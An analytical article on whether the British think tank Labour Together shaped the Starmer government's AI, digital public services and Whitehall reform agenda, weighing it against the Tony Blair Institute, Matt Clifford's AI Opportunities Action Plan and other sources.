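# Labour Together's influence on the Starmer government's AI and state reform agenda

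## Labour Together and its technology policy before the 2024 election

Labour Together was a British think tank close to the leadership of the Labour Party. It helped Keir Starmer win that leadership in 2020, and several people who worked for it later held posts in the government he led from July 2024 to July 2026. That government made artificial intelligence (AI), digital public services and the reform of Whitehall, the central civil service, a large part of its programme. It is hard to establish whether Labour Together shaped policy in these areas. Journalists often described it as the source of Starmer's ideas, but others were pressing for much the same things, above all the Tony Blair Institute (TBI), the former prime minister's policy institute. Labour Together renamed itself ThinkLabour in May 2026.

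### From Common Good Labour to think tank

John Clarke incorporated the group as Common Good Labour in June 2015, a month after Labour's second consecutive general election defeat. Clarke had been director of Blue Labour, a small movement in the party that combines left-wing economics with social conservatism. The group soon changed its name to Labour Together, and three MPs, Jon Cruddas, Lisa Nandy and Steve Reed, formed its steering committee. Jeremy Corbyn, the left-winger who led Labour until 2020, became leader three months after the group was incorporated. Eaton points out in *What does Labour Together want?*, a profile from May 2024, that these dates rule out the popular story that moderates founded the group to resist him.

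Morgan McSweeney, later Starmer's chief of staff in Downing Street, became director of Labour Together in 2017. His team polled party members and sorted them into "instrumentalists", who would back anyone likely to win an election, "idealists", who saw in Corbyn whatever they hoped for, and "ideologues", veterans of the 1970s and 1980s left who had rejoined for Corbyn. The team judged that a successor would need the support of all the instrumentalists and more than a third of the idealists, and would have to have served under Corbyn. They chose Starmer, and McSweeney directed his campaign. Starmer won the Labour leadership in April 2020 with 56.2% of the vote.

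For two years after that, the group went back to developing ideas. Hannah O'Rourke, the acting director, oversaw a review of the 2019 election defeat and then a programme of about 50 papers, which ended in *Labour's Covenant* (2022), a plan for national reconstruction. Its backers wanted the shadow cabinet, the opposition's team of would-be ministers, to debate it. Rutherford (2023), who was involved, recalls in *What is Labour Together?* that the leadership did not want a debate. O'Rourke left, the document disappeared from the website, and a new Labour Together appeared that, in Rutherford's words, "answered to the leader's office".

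Josh Simons, a political theorist who had worked on AI at Facebook, became Labour Together's director in October 2022. He told Eaton that the group would be open about wanting Labour in power, declare its donations, and do political work that other organisations could not. Simons later became minister for digital ID, and resigned in February 2026 after reports that Labour Together had paid for an investigation of journalists while he was director.

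Labour Together received £1.74 million in the year to late March 2024, up from £165,000 the year before, and grew from one member of staff to 34 in about a year and a half. The main donors were Gary Lubner, the former head of the group that owns Autoglass; the philanthropist Trevor Chinn; and the investor Martin Taylor. Between 2017 and 2020, when McSweeney was director, Labour Together failed to declare £730,000 of donations on time, which it blamed on human error. The Electoral Commission, which regulates political donations, found more than 20 breaches of the law and fined Labour Together £14,250 in September 2021.

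By October 2024 Labour Together had also donated £1.5 million to more than 100 Labour MPs, in sums from £5,000 to £137,168. According to Eaton, it paid for staff in the offices of nine shadow cabinet ministers before the election. Eaton names only eight of them, including Rachel Reeves, the shadow chancellor, and David Lammy, the shadow foreign secretary. Peter Kyle, who held the technology brief, is not one of the eight.

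### Influence and boasting

By autumn 2023, the press was describing Labour Together as powerful within the party. Politico called it an "influential think tank quietly shaping the direction of the party", and the Guardian credited it with giving Starmer the initiative. PoliticsHome's *New Wonkocracy* called it arguably the most influential of the progressive think tanks. On the left, Tribune's *Behind Labour Together* (2024) took up the columnist Andrew Marr's description of a contest between Labour Together and TBI for control of the party's future.

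Cruddas, who left in the summer of 2023, complained of "boasting" about the group's work and said that many people were reinterpreting history for their own purposes. His complaint has some merit. Labour Together did not publicly claim a part in Starmer's leadership campaign until after 2022. Its 2023 report, *Red Shift*, credited the group with having "united the party behind" that campaign. A later page on its website, *Our story*, named eight MPs as the people who had built the organisation, seven of them by then in Starmer's top team, and left out Clarke and Blue Labour. Labour Together depends on donations, so it has reason to claim as much influence as it can, which makes its own statements less reliable.

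Rutherford's remark about the leader's office also raises the possibility that Labour Together took its direction from Starmer's team. If so, a match between one of its papers and a later policy might only mean that the leadership had used it to publish what it already wanted. Some of Labour Together's best-known publications fit that description, including Reeves's pamphlet on the economy and a paper setting out Lammy's foreign policy doctrine.

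### Simons on machine learning and platforms

Simons at least arrived with ideas about AI that had not come from the leader's office. In *Utilities for Democracy*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, Simons and Ghosh (2020) argued that Facebook and Google had become part of the infrastructure of public debate. Each company has far more material than it can show any one person, so it uses machine learning to predict what that person will find relevant and ranks the material accordingly. People mostly look at what comes first, so whoever designs the ranking decides much of what the public reads.

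Simons and Ghosh argued that these design choices can never be neutral. For example, if women have tended to click on advertisements for worse-paid jobs, a model that predicts who will click on which advertisement will go on showing women worse-paid jobs, though nobody programmed it to. Rules about hate speech or misinformation likewise favour some groups and values over others. They concluded that one company's unilateral control over such choices is objectionable in a democracy, whatever rules the company picks, and that the state should regulate both firms as public utilities. Simons was a paid consultant to Facebook's Responsible AI team at the time. Brookings' *Utilities for democracy* page discloses this and states that the company had no part in the report.

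In *Algorithms for the People*, Simons (2023) extended the argument to the public sector, where police forces use predictions to decide where to send officers, judges use them in bail decisions, and welfare agencies use them to decide which children are at risk. The book's main example, as Lily Hu describes it in her review for Boston Review (2024), is software in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that scores each report of possible child maltreatment. Staff must take up any case that scores above a set threshold, unless someone overrides the score and accepts a review of that decision. Simons argues that the choices of data and threshold are political, even though they look technical. He also sees an opportunity, because an institution that has to write down what it is predicting, and why, opens its goals to public argument.

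Simons proposed an AI Equality Act that would require institutions using predictive tools to show reasonable efforts not to compound social inequalities and, in some settings, to reduce them. He also proposed turning large platforms into "democratic utilities", which citizens would help to design and govern. The platform proposal went further than the 2020 paper because Simons had come to think that giving state-appointed regulators control of public debate itself threatened political equality.

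Hu admires the book but doubts that the software raised the stakes in Allegheny County, because decisions about removing children were just as grave when caseworkers made them unaided. Hu argues that Simons compares the tool with an imaginary caseworker full of empathy and local knowledge, although the historical record includes a good deal of bias and coercion. Hu thinks the fair comparison is between whole systems, human and machine, each with its faults. This seems right, and it matters for any government thinking of automating its services, because it removes the presumption that the old way of deciding was safer. Hu also thinks Simons says too little about how citizens would win such power from profitable companies.

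Almost none of this programme appeared in Labour Together's published policy. When Eaton asked in 2024 what defined the organisation, Simons named the cost of living, crime and anti-social behaviour, and migration.

### "AI-pocalypse? No."

The think tank's work on technology came mainly from other people. Kirsty Innes joined as director of technology policy in October 2023 from TBI, where she had worked on technology in public services since 2019. Emily Middleton, an outside policy fellow who was unpaid or part-time, was a partner at Public Digital, a consultancy that advises governments on digital services. Both later worked in government.

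 Labour Together listed its fellows separately from its staff, and whether Middleton's fellowship carried any pay is unclear.

*AI-pocalypse?*, by Middleton and Innes, came out in November 2023, as the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met technology companies and foreign leaders at Bletchley Park to discuss AI safety. The paper objected that Sunak's guests were talking behind closed doors about existential risk, the possibility that AI might destroy humanity, while ignoring ways in which technology was already changing working lives. Its main evidence was Labour Together's polling, in which 82% of respondents were concerned about AI spreading misinformation, 73% about job losses and 72% about employers using AI to monitor or control people at work. Existential risk ranked fourth among their concerns.

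This argument is sound enough about politics but weak about risk, since a ranking of voters' worries cannot show which dangers are real, and fourth place still suggests some concern. It also sat a little awkwardly with Labour's own front bench. Kyle wanted rules on reporting, safety testing and security for the developers of "frontier AI", the most advanced general-purpose models. In the same article, New Statesman (2023) quoted Innes calling Labour's approach "much more down to Earth" than the Conservatives' and less concerned with what might happen in 50 years.

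The more useful half of the paper concerned public services. People liked technology in general, with 53% seeing more opportunity than risk in it and 10% the reverse. They were warier of AI, with 46% more concerned than excited and 11% more excited than concerned. But support was higher when the pollsters asked about particular uses. Some 69% favoured AI that helps hospitals predict admissions and manage beds, 68% favoured using it to find tax avoiders, and 65% backed its use against benefit fraud. Middleton and Innes inferred that voters would accept AI if it visibly improved services. This is plausible, though people are more likely to approve of a tool when the question describes its benefit, and Middleton and Innes conceded that surveys are a poor way to test ideas for digital products.

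Better services of this kind depend on data moving between public bodies. The model was Estonia's "Tell Us Once" principle, under which the government never asks a citizen for the same information twice because departments exchange it securely. Britain already had one such service, for reporting a death. Middleton and Innes explained that others were rare because they take enormous coordination and because it is hard to make the case for funding a system that benefits several departments. They asked for stronger ministerial support, better infrastructure and clearer incentives to collaborate.

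Their own figures show how hard it would be to win public support for this. While 64% thought a Tell Us Once commitment would be beneficial, 58% worried about departments inappropriately sharing their data without their knowledge. The NHS was the only public institution that more people trusted than distrusted with their data, with 64% trusting it, compared with 39% for central and local government. Middleton and Innes concluded that government had to earn trust first, but did not say how.

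They ended with four questions about what a Labour government could do:

1. How could it put in place teams with the skills and powers to transform the public sector digitally?
2. How could it build public trust in its use and sharing of data?
3. How could it help working people gain digital skills?
4. How could it let towns and regions share in the economic benefits of technology?

Labour Together promised to explore the answers over the following weeks and months. No later technology paper from before the election has come to light. The next items on Labour Together's news page after a March 2024 voting poll are a study of attitudes to housebuilding and a post-election memo on AI and the state. Labour Together says in a memo on its *Reports & Insights* page that it "has long supported the concept of a digital ID", but the 2023 paper does not propose one. It also does not propose a new central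 digital department or public investment in computing power.

Kyle had meanwhile been making commitments. By late November 2023, according to the New Statesman, Labour planned a Regulatory Innovation Office to speed up decisions on new technologies, ten-year research and development budgets, and a national skills body. None of these appears in Middleton and Innes's paper.

### What would count as influence

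A claim that Labour Together shaped the government's agenda could rest on four kinds of evidence. The most direct is a proposal that Labour Together made first and ministers then adopted. An unusual mechanism or a named institution that later appeared in government policy would be fairly strong evidence. Agreement on using more AI in the health service does not show influence, because much of Westminster wanted that. The four questions of 2023 are too general to count as direct evidence.

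Former Labour Together staff may also have held the relevant brief in government. This is easy to check and would show that they had an opportunity to influence policy. But ministers hire people for their competence as well as their former employer's ideas, and a former think tank writer may end up carrying out someone else's plan.

Testimony from those involved can fill that gap. It is most credible from someone with nothing to gain, such as a civil servant or a rival who concedes the think tank's influence, and least credible from the think tank's own publicity or from opponents whose case depends on secret influence.

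Finally, a policy should be attributed to Labour Together only if no other source is likelier. On technology, the case for Labour Together starts at a disadvantage. Helen Beetham, in *Chips with everything*, a commentary written as the new government took shape, expected Blair and Kyle to set the tone, and mentioned Labour Together as a "more measured" influence behind them. Nine days before the election, an online event, *Who should Labour listen to on AI, tech and public services?* (2024), had a TBI director among its four panellists and nobody from Labour Together, which is slight evidence of the same disadvantage. Innes's career makes the source of an idea harder to identify. If she brought an idea from TBI, published it at Labour Together and later took it into government, it would have reached ministers through Labour Together without having started there.

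## Labour Together's people and the AI Opportunities Action Plan

Labour won the general election of 4 July 2024, and the next day McSweeney became head of political strategy in Downing Street, a post he shared with Paul Ovenden. In October Sue Gray resigned and McSweeney succeeded her as Downing Street chief of staff, a role with a large say over what reaches the prime minister and who gets which job. McSweeney resigned on 8 February 2026 because he had recommended Peter Mandelson as ambassador to the United States. Revelations about Mandelson's ties to the convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein had discredited the appointment, and McSweeney accepted that it had been wrong.

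Little is on record about McSweeney's part in AI policy. No published evidence connects him with a particular measure, though he may well have backed the agenda in private. Kyle commissioned the government's main AI plan, and the journalists who looked into its origins wrote mostly about technology companies and TBI.

Five former staff or fellows of Labour Together, including Simons, became MPs at the same election. New backbenchers can vote, ask questions and sit on committees, but ministers and officials draw up policy. Simons was not yet a minister when the government prepared its AI plan. Innes stayed at the think tank. According to Guido Fawkes, a right-wing political blog, she became a special adviser (a political appointee who advises a minister) only after Liz Kendall replaced Kyle as science secretary in 2025.

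### Middleton and the digital centre

Emily Middleton had a more direct opportunity. In October 2023, the consultancy Public Digital announced in a blog post, *Preparing for the next UK general election*, that it was seconding her part-time to Labour Together "to set up and help run a digital and technology policy unit". She would remain Public Digital's employee during the secondment.

Emily Middleton soon moved to a second secondment, at the Labour Party. An extract from her CV, released in DSIT's *Internal review* (2024), dates it from January 2024 and describes her as leading the party's policy work on reforming digital public services. (DSIT is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Kyle ran after the election.) The extract does not mention Labour Together, but the requester had asked only for the passage about Labour, so the rest of the CV may well mention it.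 Newman (2024), in *Did the Civil Service Commission know about Emily Middleton's "political activity"*, wrote that she had worked for Labour Together for the ten months before the election. He seems to have treated the two secondments as one. If the CV is right, she spent about three months at the think tank before the party recruited her.

Soon after taking office, Kyle announced on 8 July that DSIT would bring in AI experts to improve public services, TIME reported. The department later absorbed digital teams from across the centre of government. DSIT sent Middleton's CV to the appointments regulator on 11 July. Emails in DSIT's *Annex C* (2024) show that on 15 July Kyle and Mike Potter, the government's chief digital officer, discussed her as "an excellent addition to the department". By 22 July she had started as director general for digital centre design, with 12 weeks to work out the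 scope, strategy and structure of the new digital centre of government.

The Conservatives objected to Emily Middleton's appointment as a director general because Public Digital had paid for her secondment to Kyle's office, a donation in kind of more than £65,000. Directors general are among the most senior civil servants and earn between £125,000 and £208,100. Andrew Griffith, the shadow science secretary, wrote that a minister had in effect directly appointed someone to the civil service whose employer had just made a large political donation. The government replied that it had followed recruitment rules, according to BBC News' *Labour under fire over second top civil service job*. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates appointments, had granted more than 100 exceptions to the normal process in 12 months and said it would not take donations into account. A year later, a minister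 added that the commission had received Middleton's full employment history, in an answer reproduced on Parallel Parliament's *Emily Middleton* (2025).

Both sides could be right, because the rules allowed the appointment but left Kyle's own department to judge whether the donation mattered, which was the weakness Griffith had identified.

The digital centre is the government's closest answer to the first question in Middleton and Innes's 2023 paper, about teams with the skills and powers to transform the public sector. But Labour Together is not its most likely source. Kyle announced the restructuring before Middleton joined him, and by then she had spent six months working on the subject for the party. The chair of the UK Parliament committee that questioned Kyle five months into the job also recalled working with him in opposition on some of the department's policies. The underlying idea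 was older. Many of Public Digital's staff had worked under Francis Maude, the Cabinet Office minister in the coalition government that set up the Government Digital Service, a central digital team, in 2011. Kyle's department rebuilt that service as its hub, and Middleton later ran digital transformation there.

### How Clifford's plan was made

On 26 July 2024 Kyle told Parliament that he had appointed Matt Clifford to write an AI Opportunities Action Plan. Clifford was a technology entrepreneur and chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk science. He had also helped found the AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, when Sunak was prime minister. In *Code Dependency*, a critique of Labour's approach, Shearer and Davies (2026) saw his appointment as a sign of "more continuity than change".

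Under the terms of reference, DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024), Clifford was to draw on academic and business research and interview experts from industry, academia, government, regulators and civil society. The terms name no organisations, so they don't show whether he consulted Labour Together or TBI. A new AI Opportunities Unit in DSIT was to carry out the proposals.

The government published Clifford's fifty recommendations on 13 January 2025 and accepted them all. Starmer made him the prime minister's AI Opportunities Adviser on the same day.

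The largest commitment was to expand publicly controlled computing capacity at least twentyfold by 2030. The government's response, DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, promised to begin with a new supercomputer that would double the capacity of the AI Research Resource, a national facility for researchers and smaller firms. Private data centres would go into AI Growth Zones, where developers would get planning permission and electricity more easily. A National Data Library would make public-sector data easier for researchers, companies and departments to use.

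For public services, the government agreed to name an AI lead for each of Starmer's five "missions", his long-term goals for the country. It also agreed to set up a team to track what AI could do and a framework for buying it, according to Civil Service World's *A 'restless and relentless' government*.

### Delivery and its critics

A year later, in DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), the department reported that it had met 38 of the 50 commitments. The results were uneven:

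- Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, began work in July 2025, and the government planned to increase capacity at Cambridge sixfold by spring 2026.
- Ministers had designated five Growth Zones and credited them with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs, though the department listed moving the zones "from designation to delivery" among its remaining tasks.
- The National Data Library had more than £100 million, guidelines on preparing data for AI, and a first open call for proposals.
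- AI was helping to read a third of NHS chest X-rays, about 2.4 million scans, while a tool for writing up meetings had reached 1,000 officials in 22 local authorities.

The department did its own counting, and a met commitment was sometimes only a beginning. But the computing and the X-rays were real.

In *A Critical Appraisal of Labour's AI Agenda*, Critch and Luke (2025) doubted that the programme could do what ministers wanted. They accused Labour of "techno-solutionism", treating political problems as if they had technical solutions. Britain had about 3% of the world's computing capacity, expensive electricity and an ageing grid. Much public data sat in obsolete systems, and attempts to open creative work to AI developers had led to a dispute over copyright. AI companies and the industries quickest to adopt AI were concentrated in London and the South East, so growth might widen regional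 gaps.

The government argued that these shortages were reasons to act. It was funding computing, putting data centres near new sources of power and placing Growth Zones in Wales, Scotland and the North East, on the grounds that a country without its own infrastructure would have little control over a technology that was advancing very fast. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that Britain lacks the means, since the plan was meant to supply them. It is a weaker answer to Critch and Luke's view that the governments of Theresa May, Boris Johnson and Rishi Sunak each launched ambitious schemes without fixing the underlying problems. May's government had an AI sector deal, Johnson's had a National AI Strategy, and Sunak's had research funding and a global summit.

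A Labour government would probably have had some kind of ambitious AI plan even without Labour Together, because three Conservative prime ministers had already had one.

### Two newsletters

Labour Together commented on Clifford's plan twice, in newsletters by its chief executive, Jonathan Ashworth, a former member of Starmer's shadow cabinet. Few of his requests were new. He addressed the first newsletter, *Rewiring the state means getting to grips with AI*, to Chris Wormald, who had just become cabinet secretary, the head of the civil service, in December 2024. He wrote the second, *AI can transform the UK*, the day after the government published the plan.

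| Ashworth's request | Position when he made it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Support the digital centre and strengthen existing AI teams (December) | Government policy since July 2024 | The digital centre went ahead |
| Hire more specialists, and have officials work on a digital service before promotion to the senior civil service (December) | The promotion rule appears to be Labour Together's own | No evidence that ministers adopted the rule |
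| Build a working digital identity system (December) | TBI already supported the idea | Starmer announced a scheme in September 2025 |
| Create a National Data Library (December) | Labour had promised it before the election | More than £100 million in the 2025 Spending Review |
| Publish Clifford's plan and carry it out (December) | Kyle had commissioned it in July | Published in January 2025 |
| Give Growth Zones faster planning, energy connections, financial incentives and training (January) | Planning and energy were in the plan | Planning reforms, and energy discounts in Scotland and the North East |
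| Appoint a full-time, permanent National AI Advisor (January) | Labour Together's own | No evidence that Starmer created the post |

The energy discounts are a weak, partial match. "Financial incentives" is a broad term, and companies that build data centres could have told ministers themselves that British electricity was expensive.

The request for a National AI Advisor is a better test because it was specific. Clifford was working for Number 10 one day a week, and Ashworth wanted a designated, permanent job. The Citizens' *Starmer's race to AI-fy public services* (2025) noted that Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI, replaced Clifford as the prime minister's adviser in 2025. Trendall's *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (2026) reported that Henry de Zoete had become DSIT's AI and investment adviser, again part-time. In August 2026, after Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer,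 a director general, Ollie Ilott, took charge of an AI Taskforce at the centre of government, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Ilott's post is the closest to what Ashworth wanted, but it involves leading a civil service team, and there is no sign that it came from a newsletter written 19 months earlier.

The most striking number in Ashworth's December newsletter was an estimate, which he credited to TBI, that AI could bring £40 billion a year in public-sector productivity improvements. His wording is almost identical to the TBI sentence quoted by The Political Quarterly. The estimate has a shaky basis. According to Shearer and Davies, TBI used ChatGPT to sort public-sector tasks and predict which ones AI could do, then counted the savings as though AI would replace the work like for like. Shearer had once worked for TBI.

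### TBI, Faculty and Clifford

The £40 billion figure came from a report that TBI wrote with Faculty, a British AI company that sells software and advice to government. The report came out six weeks before the election, and Tom Westgarth of TBI was one of its three authors. The press release, Tony Blair Institute's *AI could save government £200 billion over five years* (2024), gave the savings as a five-year total and called on the next government to adopt a hundred-day plan.

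Westgarth then went to work in DSIT. *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* (Shone, 2026), an investigation for the news site openDemocracy, found that TBI had paid for him to spend 11 months there from November 2024. Westgarth wrote on LinkedIn that he had played a key role in drafting the Action Plan. He may have overstated his role, since people have reason to do so on LinkedIn and he arrived more than three months after Clifford started. But he was in the department for the two months before the plan came out and for most of the first year of its implementation. Nobody from Labour Together is known to have had a comparable role in the plan.

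TBI had paid for Kyle to attend its science and technology policy programme in Brussels in 2023, and Jeegar Kakkad, a TBI director, was working part-time with Labour on technology policy that autumn, according to Sifted's *The brains behind UK Labour's tech policy* (2023). Sifted placed Kakkad and Innes in the same "second orbit" around Labour's own politicians and advisers. Laura Gilbert, who had led the government's technical AI team, left and then returned to DSIT for four months, to hand over her team, she said. She was on secondment from the Ellison Institute of Technology during that time, and then became head of AI at TBI.

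During the 2024 campaign, Faculty lent Kyle a member of staff one day a week for two months, which Labour valued at £36,000. That October, it sent someone to DSIT for four months. Faculty later won its two largest public contracts, worth £6 million and £4.5 million, from departments other than DSIT. Among the secondees openDemocracy named, it recorded only Middleton as having worked at Labour Together. Public Digital had sent Middleton to Kyle's office before the election.

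The government told openDemocracy that it made "no apologies" for bringing in outside expertise and that the usual ethics rules applied to secondees. TBI said Westgarth had announced his secondment at the time. In their replies, neither disputed that these people were close to the policy.

Clifford had been a shareholder in Faculty. Until February 2025, a month after the plan came out, DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2024) did not record that he had sold his shares. Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* found that he had financial interests in almost 500 technology firms. Clifford said that DSIT had put suitable safeguards in place. In 2026 he joined the American AI company Anthropic. Darling (2026) complained in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI* that British start-ups would now be competing against the man who was supposed to be their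 champion.

Of these rivals, Clifford has the best claim to have shaped the plan, since he wrote it and ministers accepted every recommendation. TBI's claim is good but easy to exaggerate. In August 2024 Laurie Clarke (2024) reported in Politico that "a tight knot of Blairite ministers" was carrying forward Blair's vision, and the plan suited that vision. Yet two of TBI's most distinctive proposals, a digital assistant for every citizen and a "National Policy Twin" to speed up planning, are not among the plan's main measures. Judged by whether ministers adopted its specific proposals, TBI had less influence than its reputation suggests, though its claim is still stronger than Labour Together's because it had someone involved in the plan.

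### The missing law on frontier AI

Labour's manifesto also promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", which Clifford's plan did not deliver. In February 2024 Kyle had told the BBC that a Labour government would legally require developers to share the safety test results they were then sharing voluntarily. His July statement commissioning the plan also promised next steps on regulating frontier AI. The law firm BCLP (2025) found that the government's response to Clifford in January 2025 did not clarify the rules further. By January 2026 DSIT could report that its safety institute, renamed the AI Security Institute, had tested 30 frontier models, but Starmer left office in July 2026 without passing the promised law.

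There is no evidence that Labour Together caused the delay, though it seems to have let the manifesto pledge drop without working against it. Innes told TIME in July 2024 that Britain could find a middle way between light American regulation and heavier European rules. She also argued for faster legislation, complaining that the Online Safety Act had taken six years to become law and saying that government had to be "much quicker". But Middleton and Innes had played down existential risk in 2023, and Ashworth's newsletters did not ask ministers to keep the pledge. In his December newsletter he wrote that many on the left had been too cautious about privacy and safety, though he also wanted the civil service to make full use of the safety institute.

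Labour Together put more effort into a narrower harm, "nudification" tools, which make fake nude images of real people. TIME reported that Labour had considered the think tank's proposal to outlaw these tools by placing restrictions on their developers. This specific idea reached the party's policymakers, and the record does not show the same for anything Ashworth asked for in his newsletters. But the proposal concerned online abuse and had little to do with the economic and public-service programme that Clifford wrote.

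## Missions, Project Chainsaw and the reform of Whitehall

Starmer announced his five missions in February 2023, when he was leader of the opposition and before Clifford's plan. British government works through departments, each with its own minister, budget and officials, and no single department covers all of a problem like knife crime. Mission-driven government meant getting departments, councils and businesses to work together on each of the five goals.

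*Starmer still lacks a true mission* (Eaton, 2025) traces the missions approach to the economist Mariana Mazzucato and names Peter Hyman as its champion. Hyman had written speeches for Tony Blair and advised Starmer from 2022 to 2024. Poddtoppen's podcast listing *The plans they are a changing* describes him as "a key player in designing Labour's missions". No source found credits Labour Together with them. Hyman wrote a paper for the think tank in September 2025, but the missions were two and a half years old by then.

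The prime minister was to chair boards overseeing the missions, with help from outside experts, according to the Institute for Government, a think tank. In January 2025 The Independent reported the institute's finding that the boards "have not yet gripped their tasks". The government had set them up alongside its existing structures without giving them authority over those structures. The 2025 spending review still allocated money by department rather than by priority.

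The Institute for Government's *Reflecting on Keir Starmer's premiership*, from July 2026, blames a lack of preparation in opposition, when Labour had done little thinking about how to put the missions into practice. If Labour Together developed the party's ideas for governing, as its admirers said, it had not done this part of the work.

### The Plan for Change

In December 2024 Starmer published his Plan for Change, which set six "milestones" for the government. Newsio's *Missions, first steps and milestones* (2024) lets readers compare these with the original missions.

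| Mission, February 2023 | Milestone, December 2024 |
|---|---|
| Highest sustained growth in the G7 group of rich countries | Higher living standards across the UK, with G7 growth as an "aim" |
| Zero-carbon electricity by 2030 | At least 95% clean power by 2030 |
| Halve serious violent crime | 13,000 more police and support officers in neighbourhood roles, and a named officer for each neighbourhood |
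| Reform childcare and education to remove barriers to opportunity | 75% of five-year-olds ready to learn when they start school |
| An NHS "fit for the future", with fewer deaths from the biggest killers | 92% of patients waiting no more than 18 weeks for planned treatment |
| None | 1.5 million homes in England and decisions on 150 major infrastructure projects |

Starmer formally kept the missions, but the milestones were nearer and easier to measure. Official forecasts already showed the government meeting the living standards milestone. Hyman accepted that ministers had to prioritise, but thought they had done so "at the expense of an ambitious, long-term agenda", as Eaton quotes him.

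The evidence that McSweeney played a part in this change is thin. LabourList (2024) noted a tilt "from governing mode back towards campaign mode" and predicted that many people would attribute it to the newly promoted McSweeney, but that is a guess about other people's opinions. Newsio reported that the focus had shifted after the missions' original architects left, which is consistent with his involvement, but it did not name anyone. McSweeney may well have preferred targets that voters could recognise, but he had stopped running Labour Together more than four years earlier, and his preferences were not necessarily the think tank's.

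### Freedman on mayors

In October 2024, Labour Together published its own detailed proposal on public services, *Public Service Reform and Devolution*, by the policy analyst Sam Freedman. England's regional mayors lead combined authorities, which are groups of neighbouring councils, and deal mainly with transport, housing and adult skills. Freedman wanted them to oversee public services as well.

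His strongest example was Greater Manchester, where services had worked together on probation for a decade and women reoffended at half the rate elsewhere. In Barnsley, a new diagnostic centre in a shopping centre had helped raise breast cancer screening from 50% to 72% of the target population. But the hospital and the council had set it up together, so it is weak evidence for giving powers to mayors.

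About ten weeks later the government published a white paper on English devolution. The Institute for Government's *Nine things we learned from the English devolution white paper* describes what was in it, and Freedman's five principles compare with government policy as follows:

- **Wider powers for mayors, with deputies to run services.** The white paper let mayors appoint and pay "commissioners" to lead on key functions, and gave mayors a place on local NHS partnerships.
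- **First refusal on delivering new national programmes.** Areas could ask for more powers and would get a reasoned reply, which is a weaker right.
- **A public services block in mayors' budgets.** Six areas were to get "integrated settlements", single budgets that they could spend flexibly. The institute mentions no such block.
- **Regional expertise in buying care.** The government later introduced regional cooperatives to commission children's social care, an idea that an independent review had put forward in 2022.
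- **Matching boundaries for public services.** The white paper made this one of its criteria for drawing new mayoral areas.

Two or three of these are reasonable matches, but Labour Together is not their most likely source. Labour's manifesto had already promised wider devolution, and a 118-page white paper was probably well advanced by October. The text also includes several of the Institute for Government's earlier recommendations, among them the right to a reasoned reply.

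The government also moved away from Freedman's main idea. It passed a devolution act and gave some mayors single budgets, which *On home ground*, by another think tank, IPPR, calls an impressive start. But the Institute for Government's *Devolution, integration, prevention* (2026) found that ministers were taking more control over the NHS, the police and schools. Departments seemed to be drawing their new boundaries independently. The NHS was merging its 42 local planning boards into 26, so each would deal with nearly six councils.

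Burnham's government moved closer to Freedman's position in July 2026, when, according to the Institute for Government, it committed to matching boundaries, pooled budgets and more control for mayors over employment support. But Burnham had been mayor of Greater Manchester and Freedman took much of his evidence from there, so both may have drawn on the same experience. There was also a more direct connection, as JP Spencer, ThinkLabour's head of devolution policy, had reportedly been advising Burnham (Eichler, 2026, *Think tank calls for more devolution and digitisation to fix public services*).

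### From papers to private conversations

In January 2025 The Times reported that Labour Together was losing donors and had made redundancies, and that up to 15% of its staff had left since the previous summer. One source thought it no longer had "much of a purpose or sense of direction". Ashworth made few appearances, and Matthew Upton, the director of policy, was taking decisions instead. One member told the paper that the group had moved from speaking publicly about policy to trying to influence it through private conversations with ministers and special advisers.

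This makes its influence much harder to trace. Anyone can compare Freedman's report with the white paper, but a conversation usually leaves no dated text to check. If a minister adopts a measure after talking to Labour Together, an outsider cannot tell whether the think tank proposed it or only heard about it and approved. Outsiders also cannot see which suggestions ministers turned down, because nobody publishes a list of them.

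Anonymous complaints from a shrinking organisation deserve some caution, because people who have lost their jobs, or expect to, may judge it unfairly. But if The Times was right about the decline, Labour Together also had fewer people to design a reform of the state.

### Project Chainsaw

Six weeks later, on 11 March, the Guardian reported that Labour Together was working on plans, nicknamed Project Chainsaw, to reshape the state. The measures under study included dismissing officials for poor performance, merging or abolishing departments, and reforming planning. The name recalled a stunt in which Elon Musk waved a chainsaw to advertise his cuts to the American government. Labour Together itself drew a comparison with Javier Milei, the Argentine president who had made the chainsaw his emblem.

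The Guardian reported only that No 10 was taking a close interest in the think tank's work, while officials were separately drawing up plans for arm's-length bodies, or quangos.

In a speech in Hull on 13 March on reforming the state, Starmer announced that the government would abolish NHS England, the body that ran the health service at a distance from ministers. He complained of a "cottage industry of checkers and blockers" among quangos and regulators, and promised to cut the cost of regulation for businesses by 25%. He said officials should not spend time on tasks that digital tools or AI could do better and faster. BBC News' *NHS England to be axed as role returns to government control* noted that there were still more than 300 quangos, and that Labour had created more than 20 since the election.

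After the speech, Starmer told an interviewer that AI and technology needed "to be driven from No.10" because departments would not move quickly enough by themselves, PublicTechnology reported. He had promised to send teams into every department. Before the speech, the government had briefed journalists on a target for one in ten civil servants to work in digital or data jobs by 2030.

Starmer took care to reject the chainsaw approach. According to the Institute for Government's *Five things we learned from Keir Starmer’s speech on reforming the state*, he repeatedly contrasted his plan with the rhetoric of Musk and Donald Trump and declared his belief in "an active state". But a briefing about "project chainsaw" had already done damage. Gus O'Donnell, a former head of the civil service, blamed the briefing and called the government's messages to officials "nothing short of disastrous".

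Some of the press then treated the think tank's project as the prime minister's. Hohler, in *Labour's 'Project Chainsaw' begins by abolishing NHS England*, cited a Sky News journalist who described the abolition as part of Starmer's "Project Chainsaw". That description conflates two pieces of work that the Guardian had reported as separate.

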